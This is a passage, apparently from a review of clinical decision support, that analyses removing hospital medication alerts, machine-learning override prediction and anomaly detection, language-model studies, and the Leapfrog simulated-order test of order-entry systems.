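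The informatics team wanted to retire the pop-up, but infection control staff feared that even fewer patients would get precautions. The team tried smaller changes first. It added a button for staff who were not caring for the patient, but alerts increased because the button closed the pop-up without preventing it from returning. Requiring two symptoms instead of one reduced the alerts, but the share of patients with correct precautions fell to 14%.

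In March 2023 the team removed the pop-up everywhere except outpatient clinics. The software began adding the precautions to a COVID-19 test order when the doctor marked the patient as symptomatic. Alerts fell to about 1,450 a week, and the share of patients with correct precautions rose to 61%. On average, precautions had come about 20 minutes after the test order, and now came slightly before it.

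The new design took effect once the doctor had decided that COVID-19 was possible, and it made the right action the default. These features probably mattered more than the lack of a pop-up. The measure also favored the new design because it counted only patients whose doctors had ordered a test and marked them as symptomatic, the same steps that triggered the automatic order. Other things may also have changed over those months, though few would explain such an abrupt jump.

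A passive display may do less than the pop-up it replaces, because people may not notice it. One Clickbusters volunteer replaced a pop-up about children's high blood pressure with a marker beside the reading in the chart's sidebar, but McCoy and colleagues do not report whether doctors treated more children. Douthit, Musser and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support*, studied an alert at Duke for 19 weeks before and after it moved to the sidebar, and found that their measure of alert fatigue went up.

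### Whether attention to the remaining alerts rises

The main argument for removing alerts is that clinicians will pay more attention to the rest. Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center tested this in January 2014 by switching off all interaction alerts of intermediate severity. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before with the five months after. The share of medication orders that triggered an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of those orders that clinicians cancelled rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. The table covers orders with a single alert, where it is clear which warning the clinician was responding to.

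| Type of alert | Shown before | Accepted before | Shown after | Accepted after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 398 (2.1%) | 4,461 | 175 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 18,544 | 1,429 (7.7%) | 23,290 | 1,799 (7.7%) |
| Drug allergy | 2,274 | 486 (21.4%) | 2,199 | 394 (17.9%) |
| Adverse reaction | 104 | 23 (22.1%) | 208 | 56 (26.9%) |

Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, from 2.1% to 3.9%, but the earlier figure covers both intermediate and severe alerts, while the later one covers only severe alerts. The increase could therefore have occurred without any change in clinicians' attention. For example, if the first period also had about 4,461 severe alerts and clinicians accepted 3.9% of them, a 1.5% acceptance rate for intermediate alerts would produce the observed overall rate of 2.1%.

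The duplicate and allergy alerts are a better test, because their rules stayed the same. Acceptance of duplicate alerts did not change, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell. This comparison is still imperfect, because some of the later cases would previously have come with an intermediate interaction alert and so would not have been in the table.

Bayview may not have removed enough alerts. One order in six still triggered one, every type of warning appeared in the same font and color, and most of the remaining alerts were duplicates that clinicians nearly always overrode. If clinicians had learned to distrust the alert window, five months of slightly better alerts were unlikely to restore their trust. Other hospitals that reduced their alerts have had inconsistent results, and two saw no change in the share accepted. Ng and colleagues report more action even on the alerts they did not revise,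 but most of those were new, so the before and after figures cover different warnings. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes the evidence for tiering and suppression as coming from single-site feasibility studies.

### The case against removal

Removing an alert that clinicians sometimes heed may allow some harm that the alert would have prevented. At Bayview, clinicians cancelled 223 fewer orders in response to single interaction alerts after the change. Nobody knows how many of those cancellations would have protected a patient. Even an overridden alert can be useful if it prompts the doctor to monitor the patient more closely. *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* cites a warning by van der Sijs and colleagues against turning alerts off for experts, who know the interaction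 but can still be distracted or forget.

One reply is that an alert nearly everyone dismisses prevents very little, so even a small improvement in the response to other alerts can outweigh its loss. Suppose an alert is correct 20 times a year and clinicians heed it twice. The hospital's other alerts are correct 400 times a year, and clinicians heed 160 of them, or 40%. If removing the first alert raises that share to 40.5%, clinicians heed 162, which makes up for the two lost if all the warnings are equally serious. The Bayview study could not have detected such a small gain. For duplicate alerts, its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.5 percentage points to a rise of 0.5.

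The assumption of equal seriousness fails for rare interactions that can kill. A hospital can't find out by trial and error whether removing such an alert is safe. If no deaths follow in a year, the true rate could still be as high as three a year (at that rate, the chance of seeing none is e⁻³, or 5%). It is better to use an expert list to exclude those interactions from the review and to put them in the top, blocking tier. However, severity lists have gaps. In a study of QTc-lengthening drugs cited in the Bayview paper, restricting alerts to the most obvious drugs would have found fewer than half of the patients at risk of a dangerous heart rhythm, and the remaining alerts would have been no more accurate.

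Hospitals have seldom measured harm after removing alerts. The Singapore team found no serious safety event linked to its changes, but it relied on reported events and did not review charts. It also tracked catheter-related urinary infections, which one of the retired alerts was meant to prevent. The rate rose from 3.39 to 4.26 per 1,000 catheter days in intensive care and from 2.68 to 3.57 in the community hospital. Neither rise was statistically significant, and the pandemic had changed both hospitals' work by 2021. But the figures are equally compatible with a real increase of a quarter or more, so they are weak evidence that retiring the alert was safe.

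The randomized Dutch trial in intensive care is more encouraging, since high-risk drug combinations fell by 12%. But some of its units had no wider range of alerts to remove, so the result combines the effects of removing alerts and tailoring the high-risk ones. A hospital could isolate the effect of removal by switching off a doubtful alert on randomly chosen wards and reviewing charts on all wards.

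Administrators worry about liability as much as harm, because a patient's lawyer could point to a warning that the hospital turned off. But logged warnings that clinicians ignored are also a legal risk. Published expert lists help because a hospital that follows one can show that it did not make up its own standard. The Bayview paper argues for broadly accepted recommendations for the same reason. Clinicians disagree about which alerts are safe to turn off, and a small hospital lacks the staff to assess thousands of interactions.

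## Machine learning to predict overrides and spot unusual prescriptions

Hand-written filters are slow to build. Machine learning software instead finds patterns in past records, and researchers have applied it to medication alerts in two ways. Some models predict which alerts clinicians will override, so that the hospital can hide them. Others flag orders that are unusual for the patient, without using drug rules.

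### Predicting overrides and hiding the alerts

A model that predicts overrides is trained on the alert log. Its inputs are facts known before the alert appeared, such as the drug, the patient's laboratory results, the clinician's role and how that clinician responded to earlier alerts. It learns to predict whether the clinician accepted the alert. For each new alert, the model estimates the probability of acceptance, and the software hides the alert if the estimate falls below a chosen threshold.

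Researchers at University of Utah Health trained models on about 3.5 million medication alerts from 2019. They agreed with physicians and pharmacists beforehand that a model should hide fewer than 1% of the alerts that clinicians had accepted. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), a review of ten studies, compares the results. The best model, built from gradient-boosted trees, hid any alert with less than a 6% predicted chance of acceptance, which removed 54% of alerts. The weakest could remove only 14% within the same 1% limit.

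In *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) report that their best model would have hidden 294,871 alerts in the test data, including 430 that clinicians had accepted. Those 430 were 0.9% of all accepted alerts, which implies about 48,000 accepted alerts among the 545,000 in the test data. Clinicians had accepted about 9% of the full set and about 19% of the alerts that would have remained. The rate rises only because the hidden alerts are no longer counted, since the model ran on old records and no clinician saw the shorter list.

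*Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that New York University's hospital system tried in live use to filter a single passive reminder about the shingles vaccine. Clinicians' response rates ranged from 0% to 92%, so the model used each clinician's history as well as facts about the patient. It was trained to predict whether the clinician would respond to the reminder or order the vaccine during the visit. The team set the threshold to hide the lower-scoring half of reminders. In past data, clinicians had ignored 6,475 of the 6,490 reminders in that half.

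For six weeks the team switched the filter on and off in alternate weeks. The filter hid 44% of the reminders. Clinicians ordered an average of 326 vaccines a week with it on and 331 with it off, a difference that chance could easily produce. But with only three weeks of each, the pilot could not have ruled out a drop of about 10%, even if weekly orders varied only by chance. The reminder also sat in a side tab that clinicians could ignore, so hiding it saved them less trouble than hiding a pop-up would.

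A third model, from a teaching hospital in Taiwan, tailors its predictions to individual physicians in a more worrying way. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, used the patient's diagnosis and drug, the department, and an identity code for each of 227 physicians. Their best model, a neural network, had an AUROC of 0.94 and a sensitivity of 87%, so it would miss about 13% of the alerts that physicians accepted, far more than the Utah team allowed. Poly and colleagues suggest hiding the alerts that a given physician will probably reject, or showing them passively, and emailing the physician a weekly report of the withheld alerts, though that report could arrive days after the patient has taken the drug.

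### What the model learns from wrong overrides

All three teams measured the harm of hiding alerts by counting how many accepted alerts were hidden. That measure works only if clinicians had accepted the alerts they should have. Some past overrides were mistakes, and a model trained on them can learn to hide alerts that clinicians should have accepted.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 10,000 alerts. In this invented example, every alert that clinicians accepted deserved it.

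| | Alerts | Accepted by clinicians | Should have been heeded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model keeps | 4,000 | 990 | 1,100 |
| Model hides: duplicate drug | 5,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Model hides: kidney function | 1,000 | 5 | 400 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,505 |

The model hides 60% of the alerts, including 405 of the 1,505 that clinicians should have heeded (27%). Nearly all of those 405 are kidney alerts, which the model treats like the duplicate alerts because clinicians dismissed both. The model is still excellent by the usual measure, since it hides only 10 of the 1,000 alerts that clinicians accepted (1%) and lowers the override rate from 90% to 75%.

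In the inpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, reviewers approved nearly all overrides of duplicate-drug alerts and almost no overrides of kidney alerts, but the log records both simply as overrides. A model trained on such a log can do even worse if it uses the prescriber's identity. It would stop showing kidney alerts to the prescribers who override them most, such as the 40 in the study by Cho and colleagues, whose overrides were mostly wrong.

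Hiding alerts that clinicians ignore does more harm later than at first. In the example, the hospital initially loses only 10 good responses, and the time saved may be worth more. But clinicians might have heeded the other 395 alerts if the hospital had redesigned them or sent them to a pharmacist, and a newly hired doctor might have heeded them anyway. Once the filter is on, the log no longer records the overrides that would have revealed the problem.

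### Better labels

The most direct remedy is to have experts label the alerts, so that a model learns which ones were relevant regardless of how clinicians responded. This labeling takes a lot of work. If relevant alerts were as rare as Park and colleagues found in Seoul, collecting 1,000 of them would take more than 13,000 chart reviews. Smaller sets can still be useful. *Machine learning for medication error detection*, a 2026 review, lists a model that was trained and tested on 3,047 expert-labeled samples and found 80% of the positive cases.

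Training labels take less effort to collect when they come from pharmacists' routine work. A US team trained a model on 181,407 orders from two weeks to predict which ones would need a pharmacist to intervene. Graafsma and colleagues report a sensitivity of 99%, a specificity of 37% and a PPV of 9%, which implies that pharmacists could have skipped about a third of the orders and missed 1% of those that needed intervention. Because the labels come from pharmacists, prescribers' reflexive overrides don't affect them, but they are wrong wherever the pharmacists overlooked a problem.

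Patient outcomes are difficult to use as labels, even though the purpose of an alert is to prevent injury. Injuries are rare and, as in the Boston intensive care units, hard to attribute to a drug. Outcomes can also mislead a model. If a doctor heeds a potassium warning and stops the drug, and the patient stays well, the record shows an alert followed by no harm. A model trained on such records would learn that the most effective alerts are unnecessary. Training only on overridden alerts avoids that error but biases the sample, because the doctors who overrode them usually had some reason to think the patient was safe.

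To limit the damage from imperfect labels, hospitals could also exempt the interactions on an expert list from any filter and keep showing a small random share of the alerts that the model would hide. Clinicians can't respond to a hidden alert, so without this sample there would be no data to show whether their behavior toward those alerts had changed. The alternating weeks in New York provided such data, since clinicians saw every reminder when the filter was off.

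*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) notes that existing models use overrides to suppress alerts or audit clinicians, and proposes instead treating them as evidence of clinicians' preferences from which a clinical AI could learn. This would work best for overrides that clinicians had thought about, but alert logs seldom show which ones those are.

### Turning the patterns into rules

Liu and colleagues at Vanderbilt built a process that lets people see why a model expects an override and judge whether the reason is a good one. They trained a model on 2,991,823 firings of 139 alerts from 2019 and 2020, with 2,689 facts about each firing. Clinicians had accepted 12.3% of the firings. The team used three methods to extract readable rules from the data, such as "if the patient is in hospice, the clinician is unlikely to accept the breast cancer screening alert". Each rule became a suggestion to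 stop the alert in that situation.

The team had to avoid rules based on a handful of cases. Suppose the screening alert fired for 1,000 hospice patients and clinicians accepted it 16 times. If every acceptance rate was equally plausible beforehand, the distribution of the true rate is

Beta(1 + accepted, 1 + not accepted) = Beta(17, 985)

which gives a 78% probability that the true rate is 2% or lower. With 50 patients and no acceptances, the same formula gives only about 64%, even though the observed rate is zero. A suggestion needed a probability above 50% and had to pass six other tests, one of which required clinicians to have declined more than 98% of the alerts it would remove.

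This left 1,727 suggestions. The team compared them with changes that Vanderbilt had made and interviewed staff about others. They classed 96 as helpful, 76 because they matched a change fully or partly and 20 because staff agreed with them. One would stop a warning about anti-inflammatory painkillers in pregnancy from appearing on the postpartum ward, where patients have already given birth. Another would stop advice on starting doses of warfarin from appearing at anticoagulation clinics, where almost every patient already takes it.

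Together the 96 suggestions would have removed 278,807 firings, or 9.3%. Two alerts account for 92% of that reduction. One prompted staff to confirm that a patient had arrived in bed, and the other concerned unfinished lists of home medicines. Vanderbilt had already reviewed alerts through Clickbusters, so a hospital that has never reviewed its alerts might gain more. The study used old records and did not measure patient outcomes.

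The rejected suggestions are direct evidence of the label problem, because an automatic filter would have applied them without anyone asking why clinicians overrode the alerts. One would have hidden an urgent alert about suicidal thoughts from clinicians logged in under a behavioral health consulting department, because they rarely accepted it. The experts replied that the department had no bearing on whether the patient needed the alert, and that the clinicians might need training. Another would have hidden a reminder to record children's weights at one hospital, where staff may not have been recording them.

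### Flagging orders that are unusual for the patient

The second use of machine learning examines prescriptions instead of alert responses. A doctor who wants hydroxyzine for a patient's itching might pick hydralazine, a blood pressure drug, from the next line of the menu. The dose may be normal and the patient may have no allergy or interacting drug, so the usual rules don't trigger an alert. But the prescription is unusual, because few patients with a rash and normal blood pressure take hydralazine.

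*Better medicine through machine learning*, a 2018 editorial, explains the method, which is called anomaly detection. The software uses past records to estimate how probable each order is in a given context, and flags the order if

P(order | age, diagnoses, other drugs, test results) < ε

where ε is a small threshold. Raising ε catches more errors and produces more false alarms. No one has to write a rule for each mistake, and the software can catch mistakes that nobody anticipated.

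An unusual order can still be right, for example when a specialist treats a rare disease. And if doctors at a hospital routinely give too much of a drug to patients with poor kidney function, the overdose will look normal. Anomaly detection is therefore better suited to catching rare slips than bad habits. It is also hard for software to learn what is unusual from little context. Graafsma and colleagues report that a model at a Canadian mother-and-child hospital detected only 26% of atypical orders when it checked them one at a time, but 75% of atypical patients when it checked their whole medication lists.

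### The MedAware studies

MedAware, a commercial system from Israel, has the longest published record. AHRQ PSNet's *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system* summarizes the first large test, which Gordon Schiff and colleagues published in 2017. They ran the software on old outpatient records from two US medical centers. It produced 15,693 alerts for about 748,000 patients, or roughly two per 100. Reviewers examined 300 charts and judged about 75% of the alerts valid. They considered three quarters of the valid alerts clinically useful, or a little over half of all the alerts they reviewed.

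*Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors* (Rozenblum et al., 2020) reports that the software generated 10,668 alerts from outpatient data for 2009 to 2013, and that an existing alert system would not have generated 68.2% of them. In a sample of 300 alerts, 92% were accurate according to the coded data in the record and 79.7% were clinically valid. The researchers estimated that preventing harm could have saved more than $60 per alert. No doctor saw an alert in either study, so neither could measure how many orders would have changed.

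The evidence from live use comes from an internal medicine department at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, which Segal and colleagues described in 2019. The software ran for several months before it showed doctors its alerts. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions*, a 2021 paper on a competing method, reports that the Sheba software generated 282 alerts for 78,017 prescriptions and that 135 prescriptions were stopped or changed. Graafsma and colleagues compare the software's percentages with those for the hospital's older, rule-based system. The last two rows of the table apply those percentages to all 78,017 prescriptions.

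| | Older system | MedAware |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alerts as a share of prescriptions | 37.1% | 0.4% |
| Clinically relevant | 16% | 85% |
| Changed what the doctor did | 5.3% | 43% |
| Implied number of alerts | about 28,900 | about 300 |
| Implied number of changes | about 1,500 | about 130 |

(The raw counts give 135 of 282, or 48%, instead of 43%.) MedAware's alerts were relevant far more often than the older system's, and each was eight times as likely to lead to a prescribing change. But the older system produced so many more alerts that it probably led to over ten times as many changes in total, though some may have been trivial. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, an admiring case study from 2026, wrongly credits MedAware with more than eight times as many changes as the older system.

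A hospital that replaced its rules with MedAware could therefore lose many useful warnings. Graafsma and colleagues class it as an addition to the usual system, and it is clearly useful in that role because it keeps checking prescriptions after the doctor has written them. About 60% of its alerts at Sheba came at that stage, for instance when a new test result made an existing treatment unsafe. The older system did not check for such changes.

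Independent checks are important because the company has a commercial interest, but they are difficult. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* notes that the Sheba report does not explain how the model learns, probably for commercial reasons. When Graafsma and colleagues searched the literature in 2023, none of the ten studies they found had tested its model on data from an outside hospital, and only two systems, including the company's, were in live use. The other was a Korean hospital's combination of rules and a neural network for children's prescriptions. It cut monthly alerts from 1,613 to 158 and detected 81% of prescription errors.

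A larger live study followed in 2025. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* tested MedGuard, a system that learns which drugs go with which diagnoses and suggests a missing diagnosis in the alert. It flagged 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, about 10,000, and doctors accepted 56.55% of its recommendations. That is a high rate, but doctors could accept a recommendation by adding a diagnosis to the record without changing the drug. Adding the diagnosis makes the record more accurate and may help later checks, but it doesn't prevent an injury from that prescription. The study also had no comparison group.

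### Language models

Large language models can suggest changes to an alert from the text of its rules, without a log of past responses. In *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, Wright and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the logic of seven Vanderbilt alerts and asked what exclusions to add. Without knowing the source of each suggestion, five experts rated ChatGPT's 36 suggestions and 29 from clinicians who had reviewed the same alerts. On a scale of 1 to 5, ChatGPT's suggestions averaged 2.7 for usefulness and the clinicians' averaged 3.5. Only two of ChatGPT's suggestions scored 3 or more for acceptability without edits. One was to stop a warning about warfarin patients with no recent INR if the test was already pending.

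Nine of the 20 highest-rated suggestions came from ChatGPT, but six concerned a single alert about live vaccines. One of the six recommended adding "etanerfigut", a drug that does not exist, and still averaged 4.4 for usefulness. The experts evidently valued the underlying idea, since the name resembles etanercept, a real immunosuppressant. Someone would have had to catch the error before adding the drug to a rule.

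The newer GPT-4 did better on an easier task, summarizing the comments clinicians leave when they override alerts. In *Why do users override alerts?*, experts compared its summaries with those of two physicians. They rated GPT-4's summaries more complete (3.4 versus 2.7) and about as accurate, and found no invented content in them. Vanderbilt's clinicians write about 86,000 such comments a year, far more than its staff could read closely.

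Neither study used a language model to decide whether to show an alert for a particular patient. Masud and colleagues reported in January 2026 that research on language models had not yet attempted this. They suggest that one would be suited to judging whether a patient has tolerated a drug. Coded data may show that a nurse gave an antihistamine after the dose, while the reason, hay fever, appears only in the doctor's note. A model that used both could hide a false allergy alert based on the patient's history rather than on how doctors had answered earlier alerts.

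Recent studies more often use language models to find dangerous prescriptions directly. *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) compares models with clinical pharmacists at reviewing prescriptions, and *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (Blotske, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests how well they identify drug interactions. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events*, a 2025 review, reports that GPT-4 missed several clinically significant interactions in simulated cases, and advises sending every alert to a clinician instead of letting software change the drug. *Safety Monitoring of High-Risk Antibiotics Using Artificial Intelligence*, a review from July 2026, warns that language models have also made up interactions.

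GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its misses are weak evidence of how often current models would err in the same way. A hospital could measure this safely by running a current model silently on its own alerts, as Sheba did with MedAware. Pharmacists would then review a random sample of the alerts the model would have hidden, including ones that doctors had overridden.

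## Testing order-entry systems with simulated dangerous orders

A hospital that hides alerts, by hand or with a model, needs to know that warnings about the deadliest mistakes still appear. Doctors make those mistakes too rarely for the hospital to rely on real orders to check. US hospitals can instead test their systems on invented patients. The Leapfrog Group, an employer-backed organization that rates hospitals on safety, has included such a test in its annual survey since 2008. Nearly 3,000 hospitals took it in 2024, according to Co and colleagues.

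### How the test works

The hospital downloads profiles of 10 to 14 fictional patients, including their diagnoses and laboratory results, and admits them to its live record system as if they were real. A clinician then enters a script of drug orders and records whether the software shows a message, blocks the order or lets it through without a message. Almost all the dangerous orders come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died. A hospital representative enters the software's responses in Leapfrog's online tool, which calculates the scores immediately. Most hospitals finish in two or three hours, and the limit is six, according to *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020).

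The overall score is

score = dangerous orders that triggered a correct warning or block / dangerous orders the hospital could enter

If a test has 50 dangerous orders, four are for drugs the hospital doesn't stock, and the software catches 32 of the other 46, the score is 70%. An order counts as missed if the software lacks the type of check needed to catch it. The hospital also gets a score for each category. The examples below come from Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025).

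| Category | Example | Depends on the patient's details |
|---|---|---|
| Drug combinations | Clonazepam with lorazepam, two similar sedatives | No |
| Excessive dose | Ten times the right dose of digoxin | No |
| Route | Hydroxyzine into a vein | No |
| Diagnosis | Certain beta blockers for a patient with asthma | Yes |
| Age | Diazepam for a patient over 65 | Yes |
| Laboratory results | Nitrofurantoin in severe kidney failure | Yes |
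| Monitoring | Warfarin, which should prompt an INR test | No |
| Excessive alerts | Hydrochlorothiazide with captopril, which should trigger no warning | No |

The last category of orders is used to check for needless warnings. Bates, Newark and colleagues (2019), in *Ensuring Safe Performance of Electronic Health Records*, call them nuisance orders. Some are combinations that experts once thought dangerous but later found to be safe. The hospital gets a list of the nuisance orders that triggered a warning, but in 2019 these orders did not count toward the overall score.

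Other harmless orders, called control orders, guard against cheating. No system should warn about them, so a hospital team that reports several warnings probably didn't record its results honestly or carefully. Leapfrog publishes the hospital's result as "Incomplete Evaluation" and bars it from retaking the test for 120 days. Fewer than 1% of hospitals a year fail this check or exceed the time limit.

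### How many dangerous orders hospitals catch

The first results were poor. Metzger and colleagues reported in 2010 that the software in 62 hospitals detected 53% of the orders that would have killed a patient. Average scores were 61% for orders that basic checks should catch and 25% for those that need advanced checks, according to Health Imaging's *HealthAffairs*. Leapfrog Group (2010) reported that the software in 214 hospitals missed about half of the routine dangerous orders and a third of the potentially fatal ones.

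Classen and colleagues followed 2,314 hospitals from 2009 to 2018. They classed checks for allergies, routes, interactions, duplicates and single doses as basic. The advanced checks covered laboratory results, diagnoses, age, daily doses and follow-up tests.

| Average score | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All dangerous orders | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks | 29.6% | 46.1% |
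| Allergy | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Diagnosis | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Hospitals scored highest on allergy orders, where clinicians have the most reason to dismiss the alert. Kidney alerts belong to the advanced group, and reviewers rarely judge overrides of them to be appropriate. Many hospitals therefore had nearly all the alerts that clinicians rightly ignore but lacked many that could give them new information. Allergy orders have since been removed from the test because almost every hospital passed them.

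Recent scores average about 75%, according to Co and colleagues, and are still lower for advanced checks. To meet the current standard, a hospital must have prescribers enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders through software that checks for errors, and the software must warn about at least 60% of the serious errors in the test (Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026)). In 2010, the thresholds were 75% and 50%. A hospital can still pass if its software misses 40% of the serious errors in the test. TechTarget reports that 66% of hospitals met the standard in 2018 and 90% in 2025.

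### Same software, different scores

Classen, Holmgren and colleagues also compared record-system vendors, without naming them. Average scores ranged from 53.4% for hospitals using vendor F to 67.4% for those using vendor A, the largest vendor. But vendor explained only 9.9% of the variation between hospitals, and each of the nine leading vendors had at least one customer with a perfect score. Bates and colleagues found that among hospitals sharing one common pairing of vendor and drug database, scores in 2018 ranged from 13.9% to 100%.

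Most of the variation probably comes from local settings. Co and colleagues ran the test directly on Medi-Span, a commercial drug database, and the database scored 94% with every possible alert switched on. The 358 hospitals that used Medi-Span averaged between 61% and 69% from 2017 to 2019. The database caught every order that was unsafe for an older patient, while the hospitals caught 22% of them in 2018. Some hospitals had turned alerts off, and others lacked the data an alert needs, such as an accurate record that a patient is pregnant.

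Two members of the research team work for the company that sells Medi-Span. The 94% figure gives too favorable a picture, because the study does not report how the database handled nuisance orders. With every alert on, settings no hospital should aim for, the database would probably have warned about many of them.

Even hospitals in the same health system, with the same vendor and database, can differ. In 2024, scores ranged from 69% to 93% across 17 hospitals in one system and from 26% to 89% across 16 hospitals in another. Some of that is chance, because Leapfrog gives each hospital a slightly different set of orders. For a hospital that would catch 80% of all such orders, the standard error on a 50-order test is

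√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points

Scores at seventeen identical hospitals would then typically span about 20 points, close to the 24 in the first system. The spread from chance should actually be smaller, since the versions overlap. Chance can't explain the 63-point spread in the second system.

Co and colleagues expect AI decision support to vary even more, because local data affect its output and its performance can drift. They recommend testing it in a similar way at least once a year.

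### Do higher scores bring more needless warnings?

A hospital could raise its score by switching on more alerts, but this would increase the alert burden on its clinicians. Zoe Co and colleagues examined this trade-off in 2020, using data from 1,599 hospitals that had taken the test in both 2017 and 2018. Hospitals that warned about nuisance orders scored about 3 percentage points higher overall. Bates and colleagues report the same pattern and suggest that some hospitals achieve high scores by over-alerting.

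That may be true of some, but 3 points is a small difference when the standard deviation of scores in 2018 was about 15. Hospitals' systems correctly gave no warning for 66% of nuisance orders in 2014 and 90% in 2018. But they still missed 17% of the potentially fatal orders in 2018.

A hospital can do well on the nuisance orders while its clinicians still see many false alarms, because nearly every order in the test is dangerous, whereas nearly every real order is safe. Suppose a system warns about 80% of dangerous orders and 10% of harmless ones, and one real order in 100 is dangerous. The system would comfortably pass the test, but among 10,000 real orders it would produce 80 true alerts and 990 false ones, a PPV of 7.5%. Leapfrog could show the difference by asking hospitals to report alerts per 100 real orders next to their score.

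### Do higher scores mean fewer injuries?

Leah Binder, Leapfrog's chief executive, said in *What's driving hospitals' medication safety advances?* (Becker's Hospital Review) that systems that catch errors in the test are "hopefully" also catching them for real patients.

The main evidence comes from Leung and colleagues, who compared test scores with injuries among 1,000 adult patients at five community hospitals between 2008 and 2010. Each 5-point increase in score was associated with 43% fewer preventable adverse drug events (95% confidence interval 12% to 63%), or about four fewer per 100 admissions. When the researchers also counted errors that could have caused an injury but did not, they found no statistically significant relationship.

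The 43% is too large to take literally. The national average score rose by 11.7 points between 2009 and 2018. If every 5 points multiplied the injury rate by 0.57, that rise would have cut preventable ADEs by nearly three quarters (0.57 to the power 11.7/5 is 0.27). The study had 1,000 patients but only five hospital scores, so one hospital with unusually good pharmacists and a high score could produce much of the effect. Holmgren, Co and colleagues, in *Assessing the safety of electronic health records*, found no positive link between test scores and other ratings of hospital quality. A high score is therefore less likely to be merely a sign of a good hospital, but the result could still be a coincidence among five hospitals. A study of a hundred hospitals, using scores Leapfrog already has, would be far more convincing.

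### Tuning to the test

Hospitals have good reason to prepare for the test, since the order-entry result counts toward their public safety grade (Leapfrog Group, *Anticipated Measures, Reporting Periods, and Data Sources*, 2026). Dolan (2010) reports that 104 of the 214 hospitals adjusted their systems after the first round and retook the test, and nearly all of them improved. Holmgren and colleagues found that average scores rose from 55% in a hospital's first year of testing to 70% in its eighth. The long-term participants may have become safer or better at the test, or they may have been more motivated from the start.

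Preparing for the test can make patients safer. If a hospital finds that its system lets doctors order the cancer drug vincristine as a spinal injection, which can kill, it should fix that. But it might fix only the orders it expects to be tested on and leave similar ones alone. It could also turn off alerts one by one for the harmless drug pairs that the guidance names, such as omeprazole with benzodiazepines.

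The yearly averages offer slight evidence of this. The mean score was 61.6% in 2016. Leapfrog updated the test's content in 2017, and the hospitals that took it in both 2017 and 2018 averaged 58.1% the first time and 66.2% the second. That 8-point gain in one year was larger than the national average's gain over the previous seven years. But the 2016 and 2017 samples differ, and hospitals new to the test may have pulled the 2017 figure down. Leapfrog could settle the question by scoring each year's new orders separately from the old ones.

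The standard also applies only to adult and general hospitals, and its age category covers only older patients. The test focuses on prescriptions that are wrong for the patient, but order-entry software can also introduce mistakes. In a study summarized by AHRQ PSNet, researchers took 21 problem orders from reports of such mistakes and tested them in a range of commercial systems. Most went through without an alert or with only a minor workaround.

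### Adding the clinician to the test

In the study that AHRQ PSNet describes, testers could generally override alerts without changing the order. Leapfrog's score counts any correct advice, whether a passive message or a hard stop, regardless of what happens afterward. The person entering the test orders is also looking for that advice, whereas a doctor on a ward may have closed dozens of alerts that day. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, clinicians overrode 87% of alerts for the most severe interactions. If they responded to potentially fatal orders in the same way, a system that warned about 83% of those orders would stop only about 11%, and pharmacists and nurses would have to catch the rest.

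The chance that an alert stops an error is

P(alert appears) × P(clinician responds correctly, given the alert)

The Leapfrog test measures how often a system warns about dangerous orders, but not how often clinicians respond correctly. If Hospital X's system warns about 90% of dangerous orders and its clinicians respond correctly to 20% of the warnings, the hospital stops 18% of those orders. If Hospital Y's system warns about only 65% but its clinicians respond correctly to 60% of the warnings, the hospital stops 39%, even though it barely passes the test.

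To measure the second term, a hospital could ask its own prescribers to treat simulated patients in a copy of its record system. Russ and colleagues did something similar with 20 prescribers when they compared alert designs. Each prescriber would work through a normal hour of orders, with the usual number of irrelevant alerts and a few interruptions, without knowing which cases contained a trap. Reviewers would decide beforehand which responses were right. They should not count every override as a failure, because some are reasonable. For example, Leapfrog expects an alert for warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole but advises against a hard stop, because a prescriber can reasonably go ahead and monitor the patient. Reviewers would also need to score responses to the irrelevant alerts, because otherwise a prescriber who cancels every flagged order would get a perfect score.

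Some prescribers would notice the danger without help, so a random half of the dangerous cases should appear with the alert switched off. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in safe decisions from 40% to 60%, the hospital would need about 97 dangerous cases in each half. Fifty prescribers with four dangerous cases each would be roughly enough, though the hospital would need somewhat more prescribers if each person's answers tend to be similar, as is usual.

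This would take much more staff time than two or three hours a year, so a hospital might run it only for its most serious alerts. Bates and colleagues developed a less time-consuming addition, a survey in which the hospital triggers one alert for a severe drug interaction and answers questions about its design. The survey could identify a badly designed alert window, but it would not show whether doctors close a well-designed one without reading it. Prescribers in a simulation would also know that someone was watching, and would probably read alerts more carefully than they do at work. Their results are best treated as an upper limit on how well the alerts work in practice, and the hospital could compare them with chart reviews of the same alerts on its wards.

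## Alerts that block the order

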